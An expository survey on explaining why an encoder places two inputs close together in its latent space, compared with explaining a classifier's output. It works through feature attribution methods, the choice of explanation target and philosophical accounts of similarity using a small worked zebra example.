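# Explaining similarity in a latent space, compared with explaining a classifier's output

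## Classifiers, encoders and feature attribution

Explanation methods in machine learning relate a model's output to its input. Researchers built the best-known ones for classifiers, which assign a label to an input. People usually use them to find which parts of the input led to the label, such as which pixels of a photograph raised the probability of "zebra". Many models in daily use, such as encoders, do not output labels. An encoder turns a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers, and people use these lists to find inputs whose numbers are close together, as an image search engine does. Researchers began asking more recently why an encoder places two inputs close together, and much of their work adapts existing tools for classifiers.

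### Two kinds of model

For each input, a classifier computes one score for every class in a fixed list. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a two-class model, scores of 2 for "zebra" and 1 for "horse" become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the right labels get high probabilities. People choose the classes before training, so every output has a name.

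An encoder turns an input into a vector, a fixed-length, ordered list of numbers called the input's representation or embedding. The space containing these vectors is the encoder's latent space. With two numbers per vector, the latent space is a plane, but real latent spaces have many more dimensions. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google encoder that takes text, images, audio and video and returns 768 numbers for any of them. The encoder cuts the input into small pieces, computes a vector for each piece with a 24-layer neural network, averages those vectors, converts the average to 768 numbers and rescales the result to length 1. The French company Mistral, which released a similar encoder for images, video and text in November 2026, describes search, classification and duplicate removal as the same operation in such a space, finding a vector's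 nearest neighbours.

Removing the last layer of a classifier leaves an encoder. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, did this with a network that classifies X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal. Conversely, adding a single layer to an encoder and training only that layer on labelled examples produces a classifier.

### Dot product and cosine

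The simplest measure of how close two vectors are is the dot product, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

It is large when the vectors point the same way, and also when they are long. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out, so that only direction counts:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ = √(u · u)

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. If no coordinate is ever negative, as with some of the encoders that Lin and colleagues used, the cosine cannot fall below 0. If an encoder rescales every vector to length 1, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does, the cosine equals the dot product. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the two measures as strongly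 correlated in practice for text encoders in general. Representation similarity means a cosine or dot product computed between one model's vectors for two inputs. Researchers disagree about how much a cosine reveals.

Explaining similarity within a latent space is a different task from comparing the latent spaces of two models, for example by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA gives one number for how closely two models agree on the pattern of similarities across a whole set of inputs, but it does not explain why either model puts a particular pair close together.

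### Training without class labels

Without class labels, an encoder's training signal has to come from the data. The oldest common method is the autoencoder, which adds a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the input from the encoder's vector. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Developers may make the task harder by adding noise to the input, or by hiding random patches of an image so that the network has to fill in the missing pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that developers typically keep the encoder and drop the decoder after training. Training a plain autoencoder compares each input only with its own reconstruction, not with other inputs, so whatever closeness means in the resulting space is a by-product.

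Contrastive learning makes closeness the goal. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, a program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Training then pulls the two copies of one photograph together and pushes them away from all the others. For a pair of copies i and j with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, the quantity to minimise is

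ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 copies in the batch and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in cosine. The expression in square brackets is a softmax again. In effect the model solves a classification problem in which the right answer is "the other copy of this photograph", and the largest batches, of 8,192 photographs, supplied 16,382 wrong answers for each right one.

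The designers' choice of alterations determines which differences between photographs should leave the vector roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that combining cropping with colour distortion was especially effective. They suspected this was because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without the distortion a network can match them by colour alone. They applied the loss to the output of a small extra network, then discarded that network after training and kept the representation from the layer before it, so the cosines a user later computes are not quite the ones that training optimised.

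In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested the representations by training a single linear layer on top of the frozen encoder. It classified 76.5% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, matching a standard network, ResNet-50, that had been trained with labels throughout. Label-free image encoders have since grown to 7 billion parameters with the model that Siméoni, Vo and colleagues built at Meta and described in *DINOv3* (2025). Its frozen representations performed about as well as those of caption-trained encoders on whole-image tasks and clearly better on tasks that need detail about each region. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) lists this line of models under self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of another, and treats masking and contrastive learning as separate categories.

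Captions are the third source of signal. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They used them to train CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together, that share a latent space. A batch of N image–text pairs allows N² pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine of the real pairings and lowers that of the other N² − N. Images need no class labels, though Siméoni and colleagues count the method as weakly supervised, since a caption is a loose sort of label. CLIP can also classify images without further training. It encodes the photograph and a text for each class name, and the class whose text has the highest cosine with the photograph is chosen. On ImageNet this matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of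 the 1.28 million labelled training images.

Current encoders combine these ingredients. Schechter Vera and colleagues used a contrastive loss on pairs of queries and targets, but their first training stage relied almost entirely on distillation from a larger Google encoder. The distillation loss is the squared distance between the two models' vectors for the same input, so part of the small model's latent space copies the layout of the larger model's.

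### The zebra example

The zebra example is an encoder small enough to work out by hand. It reduces an image to three features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: stripes (s), hooves (h) and grass (g). The encoder is

f(s, h, g) = (2s + h, 3g)

so that stripes and hooves share the first coordinate and grass has the second to itself. Three images go through it.

| Image | s | h | g | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
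| A, a zebra on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| B, a horse on grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) |
| C, a zebra on bare ground | 1 | 1 | 0 | (3, 0) |

For A and B, the dot product is 3 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 12 and the lengths are √18 and √10, so the cosine is 0.89. For A and C, the dot product is 9 and the lengths are √18 and 3, so the cosine is 0.71. The zebra on grass (A) is therefore closer to the horse than to the other zebra. Someone who searched a photo collection for images like A would get the horse first, and would reasonably want to know why.

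The encoder has not malfunctioned, since nothing in its formula gives the animal priority over the background. A real encoder is harder to understand because its formula has millions of parameters and its coordinates come without descriptions. The example encoder maps an image with no stripes, hooves or grass to (0, 0). This vector has length zero, so its cosine with any vector is undefined, which will matter for methods that remove features.

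### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a patient's record, a score for how much it contributed to a number that the model computed. Lin and colleagues call this number the explanation target. Their example for a classifier is the probability of the predicted class. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) divides the methods into two families by the access to the model that they need. Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods use the model's internals to compute how the output responds to tiny changes in the input.

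Suppose a toy classifier reads the same three features as the zebra encoder and computes the probability of "zebra" as

F(s, h, g) = 0.2s + 0.6sh + 0.1g

Image A gets a probability of 0.9, C gets 0.8, B gets 0.1, and an image with none of the features gets 0. The middle term counts only when stripes and hooves occur together, which makes the credit hard to divide. The crudest method removes one feature of A at a time. The probability falls by 0.8 without stripes, by 0.6 without hooves and by 0.1 without grass. These drops add up to 1.5, more than the 0.9 to be explained, because the middle term is counted in the drops for both stripes and hooves.

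*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods are all variations on removing features, and that they differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the effects. The first choice is difficult because a photograph with a hole in it still shows something, so researchers black the region out, blur it, or average over values that might have been there. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), how a feature is removed determines the kind of attribution a method produces, and many of the field's central disagreements come from incompatible requirements on the scores rather than from differences in implementation.

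*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes many regions at once. It draws a small random grid of on and off cells, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, dims the image wherever the mask is off, and runs the model on the result. After many such masks, each pixel's score is the average of the explanation target over the masks that left that pixel visible. When ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE maps traced "sheep" to the white animals and "cow" to a black one. On the zebra classifier, with each feature kept half the time, RISE gives stripes 0.55, hooves 0.45 and grass 0.35. The order is sensible, but the score for grass is inflated because some of the masks that keep the grass also keep stripes and hooves. RISE scores rank the features but do not show how much each contributed to the 0.9.

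Shapley values are such an account. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. One adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, notes how much the target changes as each arrives, and averages. For feature i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other features and F(S) is the target when only the features in S are present. Stripes add 0.2 if they arrive before hooves and 0.8 if they arrive after, so they get 0.5. Hooves get 0.3 and grass 0.1. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of effects, one per feature, only this division meets three conditions together: the effects sum correctly, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's score never falls when a change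 to the model raises its contribution. The price is computation. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and in practice people estimate the values by sampling.

In the gradient family, the plain gradient measures how steeply the target changes with each feature at the input itself. It fails where the target has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on: at x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the input x:

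aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Between 20 and 300 evaluations are enough to approximate the integral. The zebra classifier's scores equal the Shapley values when the baseline is the featureless image.

| Method, applied to image A | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| RISE | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
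| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Plain gradient | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The property that sets Shapley values and Integrated Gradients apart in the last column is completeness: the scores sum to the explanation target minus a baseline value,

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The baseline differs between methods. Crabbé and van der Schaar list it as the model's average output for Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values, and as the output at the chosen baseline input for Integrated Gradients. Both calculations here used the featureless image, where F is 0, so the scores add up to the full 0.9.

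Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from baseline to input also preserve the total.

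All of these methods start from a function that returns one number, which they divide among the input features. The zebra encoder returns two numbers for image A, and EmbeddingGemma 2 returns 768, so an encoder first needs a rule that turns its vector into a single number. With such a rule, Lin and colleagues applied RISE and Integrated Gradients to encoders without modifying either method, since RISE only needs to evaluate the number and Integrated Gradients only needs to be able to differentiate it as well. The choice of rule determines the explanandum, the thing to be explained. With a classifier, the user can pick it from the list of class names.

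## What is being explained in each case

The same attribution method can produce different heatmaps for the same photograph when it is used to explain why a classifier answered "zebra" and why a photo search returned a horse, because these are different facts. The fact being explained is usually easy to identify for a classifier but takes more work to identify for an encoder.

### The parts of an explanation

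Philosophers call the thing being explained the explanandum and what someone cites to explain it the explanans, and an explanatory link connects the two. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) apply these terms to machine learning. They note that people usually want a causal link, in which the explanans makes a difference to the explanandum, and that such a link is harder to establish than an association.

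In the zebra example, suppose someone searches for images like the zebra on grass (A), and the horse on grass (B) ranks above the zebra on bare ground (C). That ranking is the explanandum. The explanans might be the grass in A, and the link would then be that removing the grass from A changes the ranking. Someone else could explain the same ranking by citing the photographs the developers used in training.

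Freiesleben and König list three kinds of things that can be explained: the model's prediction, the real-world quantity that the model is meant to predict, and an element inside the model. They argue that the purpose of an explanation determines which of these it should address, and they attribute much confusion in the field to papers that leave this unclear. Different purposes can also require different information. An explanation meant to show people how to get a different decision need not mention their age, which they can't control, but a person who contests the decision as discriminatory may need to cite their age.

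In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues drew an older distinction between explaining how a network processes data and explaining how it represents data. Explaining processing means showing why a particular input leads to a particular output, which they compare to tracing a program's steps. Explaining representation means describing what information the network contains, which they compare to describing the program's data structures. The photo searcher's question fits neither category well, because it concerns particular inputs, as questions about processing do, but the numbers used to rank the photos are part of a representation.

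Lin and colleagues give the explanandum of an attribution method a mathematical form. An explanation target function γ takes any input, including an altered copy of the original input xᵉ, and returns one number. When the target is the probability of the predicted class, and the classifier's probabilities are f₁, f₂, …, the function is

γ(x) = f_c(x), where c is the class with the highest probability for xᵉ

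The class c stays the same while the method alters the input. If the method removes a zebra's stripes and the classifier then predicts "horse", the quantity being explained is still the probability of "zebra".

The zebra encoder becomes a classifier of this kind with one more step. Let the zebra score be the first coordinate minus 2, and turn it into a probability:

z = (2s + h) − 2, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

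This is the softmax from the first section with the score for "horse" fixed at 0. Images A, B and C have scores of 1, −1 and 1, so their probabilities of "zebra" are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.73. From here on, "the zebra classifier" means this classifier instead of the separate formula F. Its only input is the encoder's vector.

### The argument

Crabbé and van der Schaar and Lin and colleagues start from the same difficulty, which fits into an argument of five steps:

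1. A feature attribution method needs one number to divide among the features.
2. That number must mean something to the person who asks.
3. A classifier supplies such a number, because its outputs have labels.
4. An encoder's coordinates have no labels.
5. So someone has to construct the target, and constructing it is part of the explanation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the contrast with an idealised prostate cancer model that outputs a patient's probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask about either probability, or about the difference between them, which reflects the effect of treatment. An encoder might also return two numbers for each patient, but the doctor would have no obvious reason to ask about one rather than the other.

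### Whether attribution needs one number

A method can technically divide a whole vector among the parts of an input. In the zebra encoder, the stripes in image A contribute (2, 0), the hooves (1, 0) and the grass (0, 3), which add up to A's vector, (3, 3). Each pair lists that part's Shapley values for the two coordinates.

Vectors alone do not rank the features. Whether grass matters more than stripes depends on the relative weight of the two coordinates. If both count equally, grass comes first, with 3 against 2. If the first coordinate counts double, stripes come first, with 4 against 3. Choosing the weights therefore amounts to choosing a single number to explain.

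Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) avoid the single number in another way in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*. They object that Shapley-based methods explain only the probability of one class, while users want to explain the classifier's whole output. Their method treats the output as a random draw from the class probabilities and compares the draw with and without a feature, using the same random number both times. Suppose the zebra classifier outputs "zebra" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p, and "horse" otherwise. Adding stripes to an image of hooves and grass raises p from 0.27 to 0.73, so the output switches from "horse" to "zebra" for 46% of random numbers and never switches the other way.

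The extra detail matters when effects cancel. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and whichever is added second lowers it by 1, so both Shapley values are 0, as if neither feature had any effect. Franceschi and colleagues' scores show that each feature is certain to change the output. The ordinary Shapley value can still be recovered by averaging their scores.

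Attribution does not require a single number when the output is a choice among classes. But a switch from "horse" to "zebra" is informative because both classes have names. An equally exact record of a change in an unnamed latent coordinate would help someone searching for similar items much less.

### Whether the number needs a meaning

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside networks. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the network itself, and how it generalises to new data, as what needs explaining. They compare the variables in a network's computation to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover. On this view, a researcher may start with an unlabelled quantity and then work out what it means, as work on sparse features tries to do.

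This shows that a coordinate's meaning can be worked out later, but an explanation for the photo searcher still needs it. A heatmap for coordinate 412 is of little use until someone finds out what that coordinate responds to. Freiesleben and König also warn that finding a matching concept is not enough, because a unit may be active when a picture contains wings, yet removing it may hardly change the network's predictions about birds.

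Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a stricter standard for a correct explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Attribution by removing features is not designed to meet the stricter standard. It uses only inputs and outputs, so two encoders that compute the same vectors in different ways get the same scores.

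### How much a class label settles

An explanation of the label "zebra" could target several quantities. The most familiar choice is between a class's probability and its logit, the score before the softmax. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two logits is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is z in the zebra classifier.

When a model is confident, a cue's effect can look much smaller in probability than in log-odds. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives an example with two redundant cues, where removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay compared Shapley values on both scales for language models that return probabilities over listed answers instead of text. Log-odds brought no consistent benefit on natural text. In tests with planted rules and near-certain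 predictions, log-odds were better at revealing that either of two cues was enough, but worse at revealing that both were necessary.

A third output is the decision itself. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) makes the point with a bank, which can use a model's probabilities to estimate its default rate and the same model's decisions to accept or reject applicants. The Shapley values for these outputs can differ. For image A and the zebra classifier, with the featureless image as baseline, they are:

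| Target | Stripes | Hooves | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "zebra" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of "zebra" | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Decision (1 if the probability is above 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Stripes get two thirds of the credit for the log-odds but only half for the decision. Stripes alone bring the probability to exactly 0.5, so the decision depends equally on the hooves.

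A more serious problem with explaining a single logit is that the attribution can credit features that don't affect the classifier's probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding 5g to both logits of the zebra classifier changes them to 6 for "zebra" and 5 for "horse" on image A, but the probability of "zebra" is still 0.73. An attribution of the "zebra" logit now gives grass 5, stripes 2 and hooves 1, although grass has no effect on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". The difference between the two logits doesn't have this problem, because the added term cancels.

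*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps made from logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while those made from probabilities did not change.

Ordinary networks produce logit heatmaps that look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because logits also implicitly model how typical an image is of its class. In their experiments on small photographs, the heatmaps improved when training brought this implicit model closer to the real data, and got worse when training moved it further away. If they are right, a logit heatmap partly explains why a picture looks like a typical zebra photograph, which is different from explaining why the classifier prefers "zebra" to "horse".

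In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) recommend explaining probabilities rather than logits in most cases. Their reason is that a feature affects the usual training loss only through the probability of the correct class, whereas tracing that effect through logits requires the logits of every class. They make an exception for methods that use only the gradient at the input, because the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

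The user must also decide whether to explain one class or a contrast between two. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a paper on financial language, describes explaining the difference between two class probabilities to show what moves a prediction from one class to the other. Shapley values are linear, so each feature's score for this difference is its score for one class minus its score for the other. A feature that supports both classes equally therefore scores zero.

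Some of the removal methods that Covert and colleagues catalogue explain the model's loss, on one example or over a whole dataset, instead of a prediction. They divide the loss among the features, giving a feature credit for making the model more accurate. Many of them require the researcher to know the correct answer.

The largest gap is between the classifier's prediction and the actual outcome. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model relies on, from causal attribution, which identifies the features a user should change to change the outcome. A consequence of the outcome may predict it very well without influencing it. In the zebra example, painting stripes on the horse raises the classifier's probability of "zebra" from 0.27 to 0.73, although the animal is still a horse.

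These choices matter when comparing methods, because a difference in what the methods explain would otherwise look like a difference in their quality. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It recommends checking that the methods explained the same number before treating such a result as real disagreement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires this in its experiments.

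A classifier's output has a few possible targets for explanation, each of which people can describe in words: the probability of "zebra", the margin of "zebra" over "horse", and the decision to answer "zebra". Because there is no single ready-made target, the third step of the argument is too strong as it stands.

### Named and unnamed outputs

Whether a model was trained with labels does not determine whether the numbers it produces have names. The hidden layers of a supervised classifier are latent spaces too. The X-ray encoder that Lin and colleagues cut from a classifier has unlabelled coordinates, although every training image carried a label. An autoencoder trains without class labels, but its decoder's outputs can be named because each number is the brightness of a particular pixel.

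| | Named output | Unnamed output |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with class labels | "Normal" and "abnormal" scores for an X-ray | The layer before those scores |
| Trained without class labels | Pixels that an autoencoder reconstructs | The autoencoder's representation |

The important difference for explanation is therefore whether the output has a name, and two layers of the same network can differ in this way. Lin and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the unnamed layer. A network trained on ten classes has no output for an eleventh, but a user with a few examples of the new class can still ask what makes an image's hidden vector similar to those of the examples.

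*TACENR* (2026) explains the representations of nodes in a graph, such as people in a social network, using a weighted cosine similarity. If a classifier uses the representations, the method weights each coordinate by how strongly the predicted class probability responds to it. Without a classifier, there is no class probability, so the method normalises the vectors and weights each coordinate by how much it varies across the nodes.

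The two rules can favour different coordinates. The zebra classifier's probability depends only on the animal coordinate, so the class-based rule ignores grass. Over images A, B and C, the plain variances are 0.9 for the animal coordinate and 2.0 for the grass coordinate, so a rule based on these would give grass more than twice the weight. The coordinate that varies most in the data may not be the one most relevant to what the user wants to know.

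A user could also try to avoid the problem by changing the encoder. Lin and colleagues mention training the coordinates to match human concepts, which requires concept labels for every training example, or training them to vary separately and then looking for the meaningful ones. Both methods change the model, so they don't help someone who has to explain an encoder already in use.

### CLIP as a borderline case

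CLIP's image encoder returns unnamed coordinates, but CLIP can also classify a photograph. Its class scores are the cosine similarities between the photograph and one caption per class, such as "A photo of a zebra". To turn these scores into probabilities, a program multiplies them by a constant, which CLIP's developers capped at 100, and applies a softmax. With a constant of 100, cosines of 0.30 for "zebra" and 0.28 for "horse" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

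When CLIP is used as a classifier, the caption vectors play the same role as the last layer's weights in an ordinary classifier, so anyone can build a classifier without training it by writing a list of captions. Each caption names the class being scored. Two photographs also have a cosine in CLIP's latent space, but there is no caption to name what that number measures.

Lin and colleagues used captions in this way to explain photographs. For a picture of zebras, they asked what made the image more similar to a caption for "zebra" than to captions for many other things. The heatmap highlighted the animals, as it did with a caption for "stripes". When they asked instead about the similarity between the altered image and the original, the important pixels in most of their photographs were spread over several objects and hard to interpret.

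The names are less precisely defined than those of a trained classifier, however. In an ordinary classifier, labelled photographs determine what "crane" means. Given only a class name, CLIP's text encoder can lack the context to tell the bird from the construction machine, both of which are ImageNet classes. Rewording a caption also changes its vector, so the explanation has a slightly different target under the same name. Averaging the vectors of 80 differently worded captions per class raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 percentage points over a single standard wording.

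*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) treats CLIP's image–text similarity as the prediction to explain, and credits words of the caption together with parts of the image. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) extends this kind of explanation to the newer encoders SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2. These explanations concern a relation between two inputs, because the caption supplies features to be credited as well as naming the target. The similarity is the same cosine that a classifier would use as its score, and whether it counts as a class score or a similarity depends on what the user holds fixed.

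### Two explanations of one photograph

When the output has no label, the user has to define what is being explained. This target may be the similarity between an altered input and the original, or the similarity to a set of chosen examples, possibly in contrast with others. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) explicitly defines its target with two functions, one that turns an image into a vector and another that turns two vectors into a similarity. To explain the similarity, the method masks concepts in the vectors and measures how the similarity changes, whereas most attribution methods mask pixels.

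The user chooses the target, but the resulting scores depend on the model, so the explanation reflects more than the user's choice. Often the application also limits which target is appropriate. If a photo search sorts its results by cosine, for example, a person who wants to explain the ranking should use the cosine as the target.

The zebra example shows how far apart the answers can be. Removing one feature of image A at a time changes the classifier's probability and the two cosines as follows:

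| Image | Probability of "zebra" | Cosine with B (horse on grass) | Cosine with C (zebra on bare ground) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| A without stripes | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| A without hooves | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| A without grass | 0.73 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Removing the grass doesn't change the probability of "zebra", but it reverses the search ranking, which no other single removal does. Grass affects only the second coordinate of the vector. The classifier uses only the first coordinate, while the search uses both.

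An explanation of A's similarity to B has to name the similarity measure, because the same feature can raise one measure and lower another. Removing the stripes from A raises its cosine with B, the horse, from 0.89 to 1.00, but lowers their dot product from 12 to 10. The stripes therefore count against the similarity under cosine and for it under the dot product. Explaining a class likewise requires saying whether the target is a logit or a probability.

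Freiesleben and König argue that an attribution method is not wrong just because it does not describe some aspect of a model, since each method describes only a particular aspect. In this sense, the heatmap for "zebra" and the heatmap for the search result are both correct. A user who took the "zebra" heatmap as an explanation of the search result would conclude that the grass was irrelevant, and could not then explain why the horse was at the top of the list.

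## What it means for two things to be similar

The photo search ranks the horse on grass (B) above the zebra on bare ground (C) as a match for the zebra on grass (A). Most people would probably say the two zebras are more alike. Whether that judgment conflicts with the search's ranking depends on what "alike" means, which philosophers and psychologists debated long before anyone used cosine similarity to compare photographs.

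### Goodman's argument

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman found that none of the obvious definitions of similarity works. If two things need to share only one property to be similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share every property, no two things are similar. Goodman also rejected counting shared properties to decide which pairs are more similar, arguing that every pair has the same number in common.

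His reason is that any collection of things defines a property, namely belonging to that collection. Among n things there are 2ⁿ − 1 such properties, and any two of the things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. If the world contained only images A, B and C, there would be seven properties. A and B would share two of these, belonging to {A, B} and belonging to {A, B, C}. A and C would also share two, so neither pair would be more similar by a count of shared properties.

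Counting only the important properties avoids this problem, but importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight and a passenger compares them by destination. Goodman also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of colourless hydrochloric acid, and one of water coloured red by a drop of dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

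Goodman concluded that a claim of similarity means little until someone specifies the respect in which the things are similar. He compared this with motion, which needs a frame of reference. But while a frame of reference completes a claim about motion, specifying the respect makes the word "similar" redundant. "A and B are similar in that both show grass" means only that both show grass.

The counting argument fails if only some collections correspond to properties, so that "shows grass" counts as a property but "is either A or B" does not. Someone still has to say which properties count and how much. The answer may change with the context, but a measure can depend on context and still be exact. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed separate spaces for colour, shape and other qualities, with the context determining which spaces matter and how much. Goodman's argument is therefore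 stronger against a single, all-purpose similarity than against similarity in general.

An encoder gives an exact measure of this kind. In the zebra example, the dot product of two images is

(2s + h)(2s′ + h′) + 9gg′

where the primes mark the second image's features. The formula fixes both the respects, animal and grass, and their weights, so the number is not ambiguous, though in a real encoder nobody has put those respects into words. Goodman thought that laboratory maps of colours and tones create a measure of similarity and do not just record one that people already had. The same could be said of an encoder's latent space.

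### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists in the 1970s mostly modelled similarity as users of encoders do now, with things as points in a space and dissimilarity as distance. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, objected that human judgments do not follow the rules that distances must obey. His alternative, the contrast model, describes each thing by a set of features. If x has the features X and y has the features Y, the similarity of x to y is

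S(x, y) = θ f(X ∩ Y) − α f(X − Y) − β f(Y − X)

Here X ∩ Y contains the features that both things have, X − Y those that only x has, and Y − X those that only y has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, meaning how much it stands out. The weights θ, α and β are never negative and can change with the task.

Suppose each feature in the zebra example has a salience of 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The zebra (A) and the horse (B) share hooves and grass, and only the zebra has stripes. The similarity of the horse to the zebra is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, but the similarity of the zebra to the horse is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The order matters because α is larger than β. Tversky argued that α is larger because people attend more to the thing they are describing than to the thing they compare it with.

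With these numbers, A's similarity to both B and C is 1.2. If the salience of stripes doubles, A's similarity to the horse falls to 0.4 and its similarity to the other zebra rises to 2.2. Goodman considered the importance of a feature too changeable to rely on, but in this model it is a quantity that researchers can try to estimate. Tversky asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles and another 48 to rate how similar the vehicles were. The similarities predicted from the lists and the number of people who named each feature had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

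To test for asymmetry, Tversky used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs in opposite orders. On average, they gave higher ratings when the question asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

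The asymmetry also appeared in a task where people did not judge similarity. Tversky and a colleague briefly flashed pairs of block letters and asked viewers whether the two were the same. One letter in each pair was a standard that the viewer knew in advance. Viewers wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. Tversky still considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings. When people judge how similar two things are to each other, neither is the subject, so α and β should be equal.

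Other experiments varied the alternatives people chose from. When students chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% Hungary. Tversky proposed that people first group the countries, and that the features separating the groups then become more salient.

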